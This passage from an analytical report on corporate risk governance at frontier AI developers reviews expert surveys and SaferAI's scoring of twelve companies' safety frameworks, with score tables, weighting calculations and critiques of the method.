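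The ratings support this only in part. Third-party model audits scored higher than governance structures on every risk, but so did pre-deployment risk assessments, which a company can carry out itself. Experts may have preferred measures aimed at the model over measures aimed at the company. Respondents in 2023 also favoured audits of models over audits of companies, which fits that reading.

Almost none of the experts thought that governance structures were infeasible. But they were asked whether scientific and technical understanding was mature enough to carry out a measure robustly. Appointing a risk officer requires no scientific advance, so their near-unanimous answer doesn't indicate whether a company would give the officer any power.

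### What the combined item left out

The researchers merged five structures, including internal audit and ethics boards, into one item, so the survey cannot show what experts thought of each one. The single rating may hide differences, since two of the five had been among the lowest-rated measures on the longer list in the June exercise. The 15 attendees of that exercise rated internal audit, chief risk officers and board committees separately, but they are too few to show which of these three structures experts consider most effective.

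The survey had no item on a central risk function, enterprise risk management (ERM) or the three lines model. It also didn't cover third-party audits of a company's governance, or reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. The closest item was external assessment of testing, in which an outside firm examines how well a company tests for dangerous capabilities. Such an assessment would reveal careless testing, but the assessor could approve every test without learning who saw the results or who could overrule the testers.

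The item on transparent governance structures also differed from the 2023 version. Respondents in 2023 rated publishing how a lab makes high-stakes decisions, but in the 2024 description, companies disclose this to a regulator. The paper's list of measures describes sharing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, in exactly the same words. This looks like an editing mistake, and it makes the low ranking of transparent governance harder to interpret.

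### Surveys on thresholds and responsibility

Two larger surveys have since touched on company governance. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked again what companies should do. They ran the survey in September and October 2024 with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 379 people, 268 of them from the OECD's network of AI experts. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished.

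The 98 statements were about thresholds, meaning points set in advance at which a company should take further precautions. A threshold might be a model's ability to help build a weapon or the amount of computing power used to train it. Some statements were about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, including whether the company should notify its board of directors, the government or an independent public body. Most participants agreed that companies should publicly disclose that a threshold has been crossed and inform key stakeholders, but did not agree on what else companies should do.

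Participants also generally agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that a company might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. This resembles Schuett's argument for internal audit, but it could equally support having outsiders do the audits. Participants wanted thresholds that external actors could verify and governments could enforce. A board that hears about a breach may have no risk committee to examine it, and the survey did not ask whether boards should have one.

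*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on who is responsible for dealing with AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 risks and rated the responsibility of seven groups on a scale from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

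Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 on almost all of the risks. One expert's reason was that developers decide a model's design and default settings. "Governance actors" received similarly high ratings, but the term referred to governments, regulators and standards bodies, not company boards or auditors. The survey treated each developer as a single actor, so the ratings show that experts expect these companies to act, but not whether the duty should fall on the board, a risk officer or the research teams.

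Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate how much precautions would reduce risk, which the 2024 survey had not done. The experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, in two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments carried on as they were. In the second, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from about 22% to 12% in the second scenario, and the estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%.

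These reductions are large, but it is unclear how much would come from better governance inside companies. The researchers did not define the efforts because they feared that more specific instructions would skew the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. For example, one expert could have pictured strict regulation and another a few more safety tests.

### What remains unknown about expert opinion

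None of these surveys repeats the 2023 statements on internal audit, board risk committees, chief risk officers, governance audits or ERM, and no published survey of staff at frontier developers appears to have covered them since. Panels that grade companies do not provide this evidence, because they assess companies rather than how well a given practice works. In the AI Safety Index, for example, seven reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

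The most recent separate figures for these practices, apart from the ratings by 15 conference attendees, therefore date from April and May 2023. That was before the first safety frameworks and before OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. That episode may have reduced experts' faith in boards, or persuaded them that directors need an independent source of information, which internal audit is meant to provide. More than three years later, the quarter of respondents who had no view on ERM may have formed one. It is also unknown whether experts who endorsed a board risk committee in 2023 would expect it to reduce risk at a company whose executives can replace the committee's members.

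## How SaferAI scores companies' safety frameworks

Surveys show what experts want from companies. The most detailed evidence on what the companies have promised comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management and rates companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues published its method and results in December 2025 and revised them in March 2026. They marked the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria and combined the marks into an overall score. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

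### The standard behind the criteria

SaferAI derived its criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Three of the six people who wrote that proposal also worked on the rating.

Under the proposal, a company first identifies what could go wrong. It then sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, such as a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Nobody can measure such a probability directly, so the company chooses two things it can measure. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous the model has become, such as by its score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, such as by how often attempts to get around them succeed.

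An if-then rule connects the two. If the model's hacking score passes a set level, the success rate of those attempts must be below, say, 1%. If the company cannot get it that low, it pauses development or deployment until it can. The company also has to decide who makes these judgements and who checks them.

SaferAI turned the proposal into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification (9 criteria) covers which risks a company tracks, whether it looks for unknown ones, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
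- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 criteria) covers the risk tolerance, the indicators and the commitment to pause.
- Risk treatment (21 criteria) covers security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance (20 criteria) covers who decides, who advises and who audits.

Other researchers had proposed ways to grade frameworks but had not graded any. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues object that a broad criterion such as "robustness" doesn't specify which practices would achieve it. Each of their own criteria has a checklist, and they suggest what a company could add wherever it scores below the top mark.

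SaferAI rated only companies that had published a framework under the Seoul commitments. Six other signatories, including the French company Mistral AI, had not published one, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. These companies have no score, so they avoid the embarrassment of a low one. Mistral and DeepSeek both received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also covers companies without frameworks.

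### Marking a single criterion

Each criterion gets one of seven marks:

| Mark | How the framework treats the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Does not mention it |
| 10% | Barely acknowledges it |
| 25% | Addresses it partly, with few details |
| 50% | Addresses it moderately, with important gaps |
| 75% | Addresses it well, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addresses it comprehensively |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

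The scale's steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing no mention from a passing mention required more precision than distinguishing between scores in the middle.

According to the checklist for one governance criterion, a framework should describe in detail what the company will do after an incident, including how it will limit the harm and share information. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic writes, "We will develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios." It lists the scenarios as a pause in training, a security breach involving a model, and a severe failure of a released model's safeguards. It also promises to run exercises.

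SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for how its policy handles incidents. It credited the company for covering incidents at all, but marked it down because the procedures were still to be written and the policy had little about what staff would do. Anthropic also did not mention informing anyone outside the company during an incident.

Another marker could reasonably have chosen a different mark, and SaferAI seems to have done so earlier. An appendix to the March 2026 revision still contains older marks, apparently from the December 2025 version, in which Anthropic has 75% on this criterion. That difference of one step on the scale changes Anthropic's overall score by about 0.4 percentage points. A single disagreement has little effect, but a consistently stricter marker could move a company's score by several points.

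SaferAI scores firm promises such as "we will" higher than optional ones such as "we may consider". In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In August, it changed this to "may notify" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. SaferAI therefore lowered xAI's marks for incident procedures, outside checks and information sharing.

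Stelling and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that frameworks let people examine a company's plans before a danger appears, which is difficult if the company can decide later whether to follow them. They accept that flexibility may suit a company that is still learning how to manage these risks. They also accept that outside audits can make up for vague promises, since an auditor can check what the company actually does, and some criteria give credit for such audits.

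One researcher gave the initial marks for governance, and another gave them for the other three dimensions. Two more then reviewed every mark for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. The team marked 12 companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 marks in total, and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. It published these with the passages each mark was based on, so readers can check any mark. But the reviewers worked from existing marks and discussed them until few disagreements remained, so the results do not show how closely two people marking independently would agree.

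### From marks to an overall score

The 20 governance criteria fall into six groups. Criteria count equally within a group, but the groups have different weights. The table shows how Anthropic's marks produce its governance score.

| Group | What its criteria cover | Weight | Anthropic's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Named risk owners; a risk committee of managers; rules for go/no-go decisions; incident procedures | 25% | 44% | 11.0 |
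| Advice and challenge | An executive risk officer; an advisory committee; risk tracking; people who can challenge management; risk reports to executives and the board; a central risk function | 20% | 39% | 7.8 |
| Audit | Internal audit; external audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Board oversight | A board committee that oversees risk; an oversight body outside the board | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | Leaders' stated commitment; training and drills; protection for staff who speak up | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
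| Transparency | Public information on risks and governance; sharing with other companies and governments | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |

The points add up to 48.7, which rounds to 49%. The overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, or 34%

In a few other parts of the rating, a company gets whichever is higher, the average mark for its own evidence or the mark for independent verification. For example, a company that gives little proof that its security measures work can still raise its score by committing to have independent experts verify them.

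The March 2026 scores were:

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
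| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well ahead of the rest. Six companies in the middle of the table score between 16% and 21%, close enough that a few debatable marks could change their order.

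### The peer ceiling

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it matched the best mark that any of the twelve achieved on every criterion. Take the two audit criteria. Microsoft has the best mark for internal audit, 50%, and G42 has the best for external audit, 90%. The ceiling for audit is the average of the two, 70%, although no single company scores that much. Repeating this for all 65 criteria and applying the usual weights gives the ceilings for the four dimensions, and their average is the overall ceiling:

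(47 + 28 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4 = 51%

Stelling and colleagues take the gap between this figure and the 18% median as a sign that companies could promise much more than they do. It is harder to argue that a commitment is impractical if a rival has already made it.

This argument has limits, some of which they acknowledge. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark belongs to a company outside the five they treat as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Ambitious promises may be easier to make for a company with weaker models, because it faces less pressure to carry them out. A practice that works at one company may also fail at another.

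The highest of twelve marks is also more likely than a typical mark to be too generous. Microsoft's older mark for internal audit, in the appendix, was 75%. Lowering that mark alone to 50% reduced the governance ceiling from 78% to 75%. Adding companies can never lower the ceiling, but it can raise it even if none of the existing companies improves.

### Why scores from different editions don't compare

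SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. It wrote in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that only a grade above 4 counted as strong risk management and that all the companies were far from it. TIME reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic ranked first of the six companies and xAI last, with a score of 0. SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and Mistral "very weak".

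For that edition, the researchers used every relevant public document, including research papers and model cards. In July 2025 they switched to using only the frameworks and scored 65 criteria from 0% to 100%, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). They changed partly because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. Large companies also publish more, which could earn them extra credit, and model cards vary in detail even within one company.

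For example, SaferAI's 2024 rules allowed it to credit Anthropic for research published in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has defined in advance. Under the newer rules, Anthropic gets 0% for identifying unknown risks because it doesn't promise in its policy to keep looking for them.

Converting an old grade of 2 out of 5 into 40% would therefore not make it comparable with a newer score. A lower score might mean that the company had weakened its commitments, or that it had never written its existing practices into its framework.

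Comparisons within the newer series need care as well, although Stelling and colleagues intend to keep the method fixed so that people can follow a company's progress. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet from July 2025, has the same structure and main weights as SaferAI's first dimension and appears to be an early version of it. Meta has 33% for risk identification on that sheet and 23% in the March 2026 scores, although only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. If the sheet is SaferAI's, Meta lost ten points because the researchers changed the criteria or judged the same text more strictly. The older sheet did divide some criteria more finely.

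Scores also go out of date when a company changes its policy. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released a substantially different version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, as the Centre for the Governance of AI describes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the new version, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation of why.

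Anthropic scored 50% on the pause criterion, which is worth 3.25% of the total score. If that mark fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would fall by about 1.6 points, to just below OpenAI's. The other changes in version 3.0 could raise or lower Anthropic's score.

### Objections and replies

SaferAI scores what companies write in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues concede this limitation but argue that their criteria cover only practices that a company ought to make public. A detailed promise may expose a company to lawsuits, but in their view this is the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. California can now fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so making a firm written promise is riskier than it used to be.

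The reply works for some matters, such as who has the authority to stop a release, because the public has good reason to want that in writing. It does not address promises that a company makes and then breaks. The rating also does not show whether a rule is good. A company could earn a high mark for defining a danger threshold precisely, even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would stay below it.

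Companies can earn marks on a few criteria for little more than tone. xAI, for example, scored 50% on leaders' commitment to managing risk, the joint highest mark, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". But that criterion is worth less than 1% of the total.

Companies might also object that the standard is unrealistically high, because aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades and frontier developers are trying to manage dangers that have not yet appeared. Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural in such a young field and describe their benchmark as aspirational. They chose it to show how far companies are from what the public expects of other dangerous industries, and use the peer ceiling to show what is already achievable.

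The objection is fair for some criteria but not others. No company expresses its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to estimate those numbers well for AI. But all twelve also score 0% on letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference, which a company could promise to do without any scientific advance.

The researchers also used their judgement to set the weights, based on how important they thought each criterion was. The results can look odd. Covering the main risks in the scientific literature is worth 5% of the total score, while having an executive risk officer is worth about 0.8%, because it is one of six criteria that share the weight for advice and challenge. Internal audit, one of only two criteria in its group, is worth 2.5%.

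The weights are public, so anyone can test how much they affect the ranking. If governance were excluded and the other three dimensions were still weighted equally, OpenAI would lead with 33% and Anthropic would have 29%. G42 would fall from third place to fifth, and Magic, Naver and Cohere would remain at the bottom. Anthropic leads only if governance makes up at least about a fifth of the total weight.

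G42's rating raises a further problem because SaferAI contributed to writing the company's framework. SaferAI discloses this, but an adviser who knows the scoring criteria can help a client write a document that scores well, even if the scoring is fair. G42 came third overall and second on governance, ahead of several much larger companies.

G42's marks also raise the peer ceiling. It is the only company with a high mark for a risk committee of managers, and it has the best mark for external audit. Without G42, the governance ceiling would fall from 75% to about 70% and the overall ceiling would fall by about 1.5 points, but the median would still be 18%.

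## What the framework scores show about risk governance

Of SaferAI's four dimensions, risk governance has the widest gap between the peer ceiling (75%) and the median company (20%). For most of the practices SaferAI looked for, at least one company has promised something close, but few companies have promised more than a handful.

The next table covers ten of the 20 governance criteria, including every one that corresponds to a practice in the expert surveys.

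| Practice | Highest mark | Other marks above 0% | Companies at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | G42, Cohere 25% | 9 |
| Risk committee of managers | G42 90% | Meta 25%; Amazon 10% | 9 |
| Committee that advises management | OpenAI 90% | Meta, Naver, NVIDIA 25%; Anthropic, Google DeepMind 10% | 6 |
| People who can challenge management | OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA 50% | Anthropic, Meta 25%; Amazon, Naver 10% | 5 |
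| Central risk function | NVIDIA 50% | Naver 25%; Magic 10% | 9 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | Anthropic, G42 25%; Google DeepMind, xAI 10% | 7 |
| External audit | G42 90% | Anthropic 75%; OpenAI, Amazon 50%; Cohere 25%; six others 10% | 1 |
| Board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI, Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%; Microsoft, Magic 10% | 7 |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75% | Google DeepMind 10% | 10 |
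| Protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic, G42 90% | Microsoft, xAI 75%; OpenAI 25%; NVIDIA 10% | 6 |

Stelling and colleagues report in one place that seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and in another that nine did. They also give OpenAI's governance score as both 35% and 39%. The table uses the marks that fit the governance scores published in March 2026, which put seven companies at 0% on internal audit and OpenAI at 35% on governance.

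The median mark is 0% on six of these ten practices, so a company in the middle of the ranking earns most of its points elsewhere. Amazon, which scored 22%, got about five points each for its rules on releasing models and its use of outside testers, but none for a risk officer, an advisory committee, internal audit or board oversight.

### Who owns a risk and who decides

Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. At Amazon, which scored 75%, the team that tests a model reports any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the plan for safeguards, and later the tests of those safeguards, before approving a release.

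Cohere scored 10%. It considers a model safe enough to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from its earlier models. That rule allows a new model to be as risky as the previous one, however risky that was.

Even when a company has a clear procedure, the people who most want a release can still be the ones who decide on it. OpenAI's leaders make all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has reached a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

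Anthropic is the only company to score above 25% for its executive risk officer. For full marks, SaferAI wanted an executive who makes sure the risk management process works, has enough staff to do so, and does not own the risks. But Anthropic's officer also approves training and deployment decisions. SaferAI gave the post 75% as a risk officer and 50% as a risk owner, so Anthropic got credit twice for one person in two roles that the three lines model tries to separate. Even cutting the officer's mark from 75% to 25% would lower Anthropic's governance score by less than two points.

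The two companies that scored 25%, G42 and Cohere, have looser equivalents. G42 has a Chief Responsible AI Officer. Cohere's chief executive delegates to the Chief Scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe, though a chief scientist's job is usually more about building models than checking them.

Microsoft scored highest on risk ownership, with 75%, because it gives designated senior executives authority over risk management. xAI scored 25% for saying it intends to name an owner for each major risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

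G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is, despite its name, a risk committee of managers: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. It reviews safety protocols, risk assessments and escalation decisions, and receives capability test results at least every six months. SaferAI gave the committee 90%, although the criterion includes regular meetings and the passage SaferAI quotes does not specify how often the committee meets. Amazon has its senior leaders review safeguards but did not mention a specific committee, so it got 10%.

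### Who can object

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as a committee that advises management. Staff write up a model's dangerous capabilities in one report and the planned safeguards in another. The group reviews both reports, judges how much risk would remain, and recommends what the company should do next.

The group's power to challenge management scored only 50%, because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. They could therefore release a model that the group had never discussed and still comply with the framework. Anthropic has no such standing group, but it asks internal teams to look for weaknesses in its risk reports and may consult outside experts before a decision. It received 25% on the same criterion for these provisions.

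SaferAI was more generous to G42 and the chip maker NVIDIA, which also scored 50% on challenge. It assumed that G42's Governance Board advises and challenges management, although G42 describes the board as overseeing model operations. NVIDIA earned its score partly for interviewing engineering teams to learn more about what its AI can do. Interviews may reveal problems, but they do not give anyone the authority to challenge an executive's decision to release a model.

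No company described a central risk function that coordinates all of its risk management. NVIDIA came closest, with 50%, by referring to "teams tasked with risk management that have the authority and expertise to intervene". That authority is valuable, but several teams with unspecified roles could leave gaps that a central function is meant to close. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 25% for a risk management working group. Magic, which builds models for writing code, got 10% for a team that will develop tests for dangerous capabilities, which may not involve coordinating risk management.

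Reporting of risks to executives and the board looks better, with OpenAI and Anthropic both scoring 75%, though xAI and Cohere scored 0%. Anthropic's staff compile reports on capabilities and safeguards for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before deploying a model, these two share their decision, the reports and any feedback with the board.

### Who checks the work

For internal audit, SaferAI looked for an independent team inside the company with the power to review both risks and controls. Microsoft scored 50% because its framework briefly mentions "independent internal audit", and no other company scored above 25%.

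G42 promises independent internal audits every year to check compliance with its policy. SaferAI gave G42 25% because auditors who check compliance may not examine whether the company has identified the right risks or whether its controls work. Anthropic also got 25%, for its plans to audit its security programme, including independent validation of its threat modelling. Google DeepMind got 10%. It promises to assess at least once a year whether it has followed its framework, but does not say who will do this or how they will be independent.

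Companies promise external checks more often. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance with the framework, and outside advice on its assessments when G42 considers it appropriate. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a third-party review roughly once a year, which it limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote a risk report and sent it to the right people, but would not have to judge whether the report was correct.

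These marks are hard to reconcile with the ones for internal audit. SaferAI marked down G42's internal audits because they cover only compliance, yet it gave G42's external audits, which also cover compliance, 90%. The optional outside advice may justify some of the 65-point difference, but probably not all of it.

The criterion for external audit also combines checks on a company with checks on its models. OpenAI got 50% for having outsiders validate its security controls and test its safeguards, though it didn't promise an audit of whether it follows its framework. Amazon got 50% for hiring specialist firms and academics to attack its models. Cohere got 25%, mainly for independent attempts to break into its systems before major releases. None of these checks is the third-party governance audit that experts rated in 2023. Of the twelve companies, only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to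 having outsiders check whether they follow their frameworks.

### What the board does

OpenAI and Naver both scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk, but they describe different arrangements. OpenAI's directors review executives' decisions and can reverse them, while Naver writes that its board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decisions itself. Naver's arrangement formally gives directors more power, but directors who approve a release are less independent when they later judge whether it was wise.

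Naver's mark also shows how much a short passage can raise a score. The criterion carries a tenth of the governance score, so 90% adds nine points. Without this passage, Naver's total would fall from 17 to about 8, close to the bottom of the ranking.

Anthropic scored only 25% because it has no designated risk committee. Its full board approves changes to the policy and receives the risk reports. The company scored 75% on a separate criterion for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that Anthropic consults on policy changes and that receives the same reports. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide to deploy a model, the policy requires them to share that decision with the board and the trust before proceeding, but not to get either body's approval.

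Magic's board must approve any change to the performance thresholds or tests that trigger the company's safety commitments, and it receives a progress report every quarter. SaferAI still gave Magic 10%, because it was unclear whether the board had a risk committee. A company whose risk committee has few powers could therefore score higher than one whose full board controls when safety commitments take effect.

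### Reporting of concerns

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer go to the board through a separate procedure. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It scored 90%, as did G42.

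Microsoft scored 75% for its existing reporting channels, which allow anonymity and protect against retaliation. xAI also scored 75%, partly because its protections cover reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI refers to a whistleblower policy, but its framework includes no promise against retaliation, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 25%. Six companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon, scored 0%.

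Whistleblowing matters more where other checks are weak, because an employee may be the only person who knows that executives ignored a warning. SaferAI's weights do not reflect this, since whistleblower protection counts for about 3% of the governance score, a third as much as internal audit.

### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed in 2025

Stelling and colleagues list the criteria on which xAI and Google DeepMind lost points when they revised their frameworks, but not how many each lost.

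In August 2025, xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Reading these documents is a poor substitute for testing the safeguards by attacking them.

xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. Grok 4, which the company released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capability. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them for that reason, but a threshold cannot restrain a company that can delete it after a model has crossed it. None of the governance arrangements in xAI's framework would require an independent person to approve such a change.

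In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind named three bodies with a role in governance: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, refers instead to an "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell who reviews a model's safety case before release, or whether the reviewers are independent of the team that built it. This lowered Google DeepMind's mark for an advisory committee, which is now 10%.

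Other changes in version 3.0 lowered marks outside governance:

- In version 2.0, Google DeepMind promised to update safety cases in response to new tests and threats. It now says that it may update them if monitoring after release shows a need.
- It had defined one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research partly by example, as doubling the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. It now compares progress with unspecified "historical rates".
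- It can now justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds to the risk from competitors' models.

These changes give Google DeepMind's decision-makers more discretion, and removing the councils' names makes it harder to know who those decision-makers are. Together the changes are worse than either alone, because vague rules matter less when a known and independent body applies them.

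Stelling and colleagues do not treat every revision as a retreat. A company might discover that its first promises were badly designed, or simplify its public document while improving its internal process. But neither company explained its changes, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Other companies also lost marks because of earlier revisions to their frameworks. OpenAI's first framework included safety drills, and keeping them would have raised the company's 10% score for risk culture. Anthropic's first policy described its response to incidents in more detail than version 2.2, which SaferAI scored.

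SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy instead of the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, because the older policy was more comprehensive. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so its marks for its Responsible Scaling Officer, trust and reporting channels may no longer hold.

### Known practices that companies have not adopted

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the wide gap in governance may be an adoption problem. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades, and some AI companies have written similar bodies into their frameworks, but most of the others have not. Risk analysis may instead be an innovation problem, because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. The peer ceiling for risk analysis is only 28%, compared with a median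 of 17%.

The published ceiling for risk analysis appears to be wrong. It equals OpenAI's own score, which would be possible only if OpenAI had the best mark on every criterion in that dimension. But Meta scored 75% for describing the outcomes it would not accept, compared with 50% for OpenAI, and G42 scored 90% for defining how secure a dangerous model must be, compared with 10% for OpenAI.

The paper's appendix gives separate ceilings for the two parts of risk analysis. They are 23% for setting a risk tolerance, which has a weight of 35%, and 48% for turning that tolerance into thresholds and rules, which has a weight of 65%. Together they give:

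(0.35 × 23) + (0.65 × 48) = 39.25, or 39%

The gap between ceiling and median in risk analysis is therefore about 22 points, twice the published figure, and the overall peer ceiling rises from 51% to about 54%. Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling and the smallest gap of the four dimensions, but it differs less from governance than in the published figures.

A different weakness of the governance ceiling is that it depends heavily on single companies. Reaching the 75% ceiling would require combining the best passages from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Using the second-highest mark on each criterion instead of the highest would lower the ceiling to 52%. That is still more than twice the median, so a few unusual or generously marked companies do not explain the whole gap.

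The argument fits some practices better than others. A company could copy OpenAI's advisory committee, and it could copy Anthropic's promises to protect whistleblowers almost word for word. But no company scored above 50% on internal audit, a central risk function, or people who can challenge management. These practices are among the most established in banking, and a frontier developer that wanted to adopt them fully would have to look outside the AI industry for an example.

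Experience with corporate governance does not seem to be enough either. Microsoft and Amazon have had extensive governance structures for years but scored 24% and 22%. Three of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored below the median. Stelling and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including weaker incentives to write detailed frameworks and a failure to apply existing governance to AI. They also suggest that frontier AI may need different practices from ordinary corporate governance. If so, closing part of the governance gap will also require developing new practices.

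That is plausible for internal audit, since an auditor who can check financial controls may not be able to tell whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was any good. It is much less plausible for deciding who receives a risk report or promising not to punish staff who raise concerns.

Some failures in risk analysis have little to do with gaps in the science. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0% on consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. A company could hold such a consultation before anyone knows how to measure the risk precisely.

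### Bodies that companies have but do not describe

A company may also score low because its framework leaves out governance bodies it has. Google DeepMind is the clearest example. SaferAI acknowledges that the company has "a large number of councils" that advise management on AI risk, but gave it 10% for an advisory committee because the framework no longer identifies them.

Google DeepMind does better when the evidence is broader. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives it a C- for governance and accountability and Meta a D+, whereas Meta leads by 15% to 11% in SaferAI's governance scores. The two ratings cover somewhat different matters, so undisclosed governance bodies are not necessarily the reason for the reversal.

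If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind's councils the same 90% as OpenAI's advisory group, the company's governance score would have risen from 11% to about 14%. If Alphabet's internal audit function had also received the 50% that Microsoft got, the score would have reached about 18%, still below the median. To match Anthropic, Google DeepMind would need several more undisclosed arrangements, such as a risk officer and a board committee that oversees AI risk.

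The explanation is less convincing for companies that describe their governance at length. OpenAI explains in detail what its Safety Advisory Group and board committee do, but mentions neither a risk officer nor internal auditors. It has little reason to leave out a body that would make its oversight look stronger, so the omission is some evidence that no such body had a formal role under the framework. Google DeepMind's reference to an "appropriate governance function" is so general that it provides almost no evidence either way.

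Frameworks can also make governance look stronger than it is. Magic scored 10% on risk reporting for saying that an employee it had not yet appointed would report to its board quarterly. G42 scored 50% for an incident plan that mostly described what the company planned to develop. A company that had a working committee but never mentioned it would score lower than both.

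## How the AI Safety Index grades companies, and its governance grades

Unlike SaferAI's rating, the AI Safety Index also draws on news reports, court cases and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Its fourth edition came out in July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it as the latest in early December.

### From evidence to grades

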